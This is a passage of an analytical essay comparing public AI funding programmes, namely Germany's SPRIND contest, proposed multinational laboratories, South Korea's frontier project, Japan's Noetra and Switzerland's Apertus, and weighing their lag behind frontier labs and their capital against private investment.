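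SPRIND announced the contest in December 2025, and the ten teams started in July 2026. Each receives up to €3 million for the first stage, which lasts seven months according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*. Up to six teams then receive €8 million each, and up to three of those receive another €15.5 million each. Funding three teams from the start would have cost €79.5 million. Starting with ten and eliminating seven costs €124.5 million, so SPRIND pays €45 million more to choose the final three later.

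That may be good value if nobody can identify the best idea in advance. Suppose each team has a 10 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent with three teams (1 − 0.9³) and 65 per cent with ten. The contest gets the full benefit only if the judges never eliminate the team that would have succeeded, and the dispute over Motif shows that this can't be taken for granted.

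The German contest has no results yet, as the first cut is due around February 2027. When the contest ends in autumn 2028, SPRIND will help the three winners raise up to €1 billion each. Investors may well be willing to fund them, since three European AI companies, AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence, raised record early funding in the months before SPRIND chose its teams. But if new methods still need very large training runs, €1 billion would pay for about one run at 2026 prices.

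### One laboratory with a standing budget

A laboratory that controls its own budget can drop a failing method without reopening an agreement between governments, so its lag can be as short as a private laboratory's. In return, the sponsors give up most of their say over where the work takes place and who does it.

Tan and colleagues propose such a laboratory, a company that would train models and sell access to them as one product. National organisations would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly Airbus's aircraft. Tan and colleagues recommend starting with no more than four laboratories, avoiding permanent national quotas, and agreeing in advance how to close the company if it misses its milestones. The closure rule addresses Seabright's worry that politicians keep failing ventures open.

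In the proposed first step, ten people would spend three months and about $150,000 on 100,000 hours of chip time. On the assumptions used earlier for EUROPA, an H100 would perform about 0.14 trillion trillion operations in those hours, 1.4 per cent of the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That is enough for the step's only goals, which are to adapt an open model and test whether anyone wants it. If chip rents doubled, the step would still cost only $300,000.

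The later stages look much harder than they did in August 2025. Tan and colleagues thought that speculative investment in frontier training had begun to taper, and that a consortium would "immediately become a global contender". They counted over $18 billion of public commitments to AI infrastructure in the G7 countries during 2024–25, which would last less than six months at the rate Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Their assumption that good open models would remain available has held up much better.

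Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries share. The think tank Centre for Future Generations has developed one of the most detailed versions, and wants the European Union to build its research hub as part of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. Its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* proposes that RAISE have two parts. The first would be a physical hub where researchers work together on general-purpose models. The second would be a set of short projects across Europe, whose directors could assemble teams quickly and would have to meet deadlines, as at the American defence research agency ARPA.

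The centre recommends that RAISE be independent of the European Commission, so that it can pay competitive salaries and avoid the Commission's procedures. It also wants RAISE to start on rented cloud computing and smaller public machines, without waiting for the gigafactories. The advice not to wait looks better now that the gigafactories will open no earlier than September 2028.

The centre also hoped that RAISE could become the main user of the public share of the gigafactories, but this part of the plan looks weaker. The centre expected public bodies to control computing in proportion to their investment. They can pay at most 34 per cent of the cost of computing equipment, so their share of a large site of the minimum size would be about 34,000 H100-equivalents. xAI had about three times as many in one building in September 2024. Combining the public shares of all seven sites would give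 RAISE roughly 204,000, but training one model across distant sites is much harder than training it at one.

RAISE would concentrate on trustworthy AI, meaning models reliable and safe enough for industries such as medicine. The centre estimates that the AI industry spends about 2 per cent of its research budget on safety, so a public laboratory might find useful work that companies neglect. But planners would have to define "trustworthy" in terms engineers can measure, or the project could be as vague as Japan's Fifth Generation. In November 2025 the Commission started a €107 million pilot of RAISE as a virtual institute linking existing laboratories. The pilot resembles the network in the centre's plan more than the physical hub.

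South Korea's planned project is closer to the proposals for a single laboratory. The government intends to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for shares, possibly in a new company owned jointly with the main AI developers, who must match the money. Development should start around March 2027, eight months after Bae first described the idea. Parliament passed a budget on 2 December that includes 4.6 trillion won, close to the planned amount, for chips, data and training specialists, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026).

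About 3.9 trillion won should provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. That comes to $290,000 a chip, nearly five times what Mistral borrowed per chip for its site near Paris, so the figure probably also covers buildings and running costs. If each chip did the work of five H100s, the cluster would equal 50,000 H100s. On the EUROPA assumptions, it could repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training in six days and Grok 4's in about nine and a half months. That capacity suits the project's goal of competing with the leading Chinese open models better than it suits a race with OpenAI.

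The target still needs a date. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the first contest also set out to build a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". A laboratory that can revise its target may avoid aiming at an outdated frontier, but its sponsors will find it harder to tell whether it has failed.

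Japan already has a pooled laboratory, Noetra. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda lead its 44 investors and lend it engineers, as Japanese companies did for the VLSI project. It will receive ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) of subsidies this fiscal year and about ¥1 trillion ($6.1 billion) over five years, according to Asia Times. It aims to build models for robots and factories, where its industrial investors have data and a use for the results, rather than compete with OpenAI on general models.

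Noetra's computing plan involves a long delay, which a standing budget is supposed to avoid. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) says that construction of a centre with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips will start in April 2027 and that the centre will open in June 2028. The opening will come 23 months after the announcement, the same lag as JUPITER's and nearly two generations of Nvidia's chips. Until then, Noetra will use computers rented in Japan. Its plan also names the kinds of model it will build up to fiscal 2030, although a national research institute runs a separate exploratory track that could find a better method.

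### Following the leaders with open models

An organisation that adapts open-weight models trails the frontier by those models' delay plus the time its own changes take. If the models are four months behind, the recent average, and the changes take two months, the organisation would be six months behind. It can repeat the process with each new release, so its total delay stays the same however fast the frontier moves. The cost is also low, because somebody else has paid for training.

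The arrangement depends on others continuing to publish their models. Many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which could stop releasing them or change the terms. Bae said many South Korean workplaces still use Chinese open models despite the national contest. If releases stopped, an organisation six months behind would be 18 months behind a year later.

Switzerland insures against this by training its own open model, Apertus. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the training data and methods as well as the weights, so other teams can check or repeat the work. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40 per cent of the text not in English, and left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training.

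Developers estimate the number of operations needed to train such a model by multiplying its weights by its training tokens, then by six. That gives about 6 trillion trillion for the larger Apertus (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion), more than half the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out seven months later and is far more capable. The size of the final training run therefore explains only part of the difference in capability. DeepSeek also had better methods and more practice, and its developers didn't need to publish all their data.

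Joshua Tan, a co-author of the "Airbus for AI" proposal, and Taylor acknowledge in *Public AI is the new multilateralism* that Switzerland and similar countries still have to close the gap with models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both from August 2025. They also want more people to be able to use public models. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility already offers Apertus over the web. The developers of Apertus are taking part in Project Tapestry, which is meant to test whether institutions in several countries can train a frontier-scale model together. AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition* describes the project as still at the planning stage.

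Governments can do more to find users than to speed up training. South Korea plans to launch a service called "AI for Everyone" on 15 December, built on domestic models, with SK Telecom, Kakao and KT among the operators. People will reach it through apps they already use, and it will connect to 31 public services this year, including tax and health advice. Bae says it performs at 90 per cent of the level of paid foreign services. That is hard to reconcile with the contest's benchmark scores unless he is measuring something different. According to OhmyNews' *'모두의 AI', 외산 유료 버전 90% 성능 무료로"... 15일 출시*, President Lee Jae Myung asked why anyone would leave a service they found more convenient, and suggested rewarding people for using the Korean one.

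How much the delay matters depends on the task. A model that is eight months old can still translate a tax form. The delay matters more in computer security, where an attacker may have the newest model while the defender's open one is months old. Bae cited cyber threats as one reason for adding a frontier project to the contest.

### The gap in capital

Even if these designs shorten the lag, critics can argue that none provides enough money. The table compares four programmes with Wall Street's forecast of AI investment in 2026, about $2 billion a day.

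| Programme | Public money | Period | Time the industry takes to invest as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean contest, third round | 120 billion won ($89 million) | 6 months | About an hour |
| SPRIND's contest | €125 million | 24 months | Under two hours |
| South Korean frontier project | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) | From 2027 | Under two days |
| Noetra | ¥1 trillion ($6.1 billion) | 5 years | Three days |

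This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the industry's total spending covers many companies and includes the cost of serving customers as well as research. A single laboratory is a fairer comparison. If private partners match the South Korean funding, the project will have about $7 billion, which is only about two months of Anthropic's recent computing costs.

Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that middle powers (countries with substantial economies but no leading AI company) are not set up to compete at the frontier. Even rich companies just behind the leaders are struggling. xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic, which Leicht takes as a sign that xAI sees no business case for being second-best. If so, a government laboratory could spend billions to reach a position that private companies are abandoning. The example also shows that money alone is not enough, since xAI had plenty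 of chips.

Advocates reply that the comparison assumes every country acts alone. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries outside the United States and China share their computing, researchers and data. They would pool the expensive first stage of training, focus other research on areas that don't require the leaders' scale, and sell reliable AI tools to industries that need control over them. Coyle's essay in Social Europe adds that governments can offer help that doesn't appear in a budget, such as public data that American firms cannot get and promises to buy the product.

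The amount of computing available to pool is limited. The blueprint estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing and China has 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else, including 5 per cent for the EU. Much of that 10 per cent belongs to private companies with other customers. A coalition could still assemble enough to train a frontier model, because the American share is divided among several competitors. But it would need to concentrate its computing on one project, and no member has yet agreed to give up that much control.

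The advocates' strongest evidence is that late entrants need much less computing. DeepSeek used much less when it overtook Grok 4 nine months later, and Motif, a small start-up, scored 47 points when the leaders had about 60. Leicht's argument is strongest for governments that want the newest abilities, since the developers of Grok 4 and its rivals had to pay the full price. A government that can wait nine months needs far less money, but it has to train or hire people as capable as DeepSeek's.
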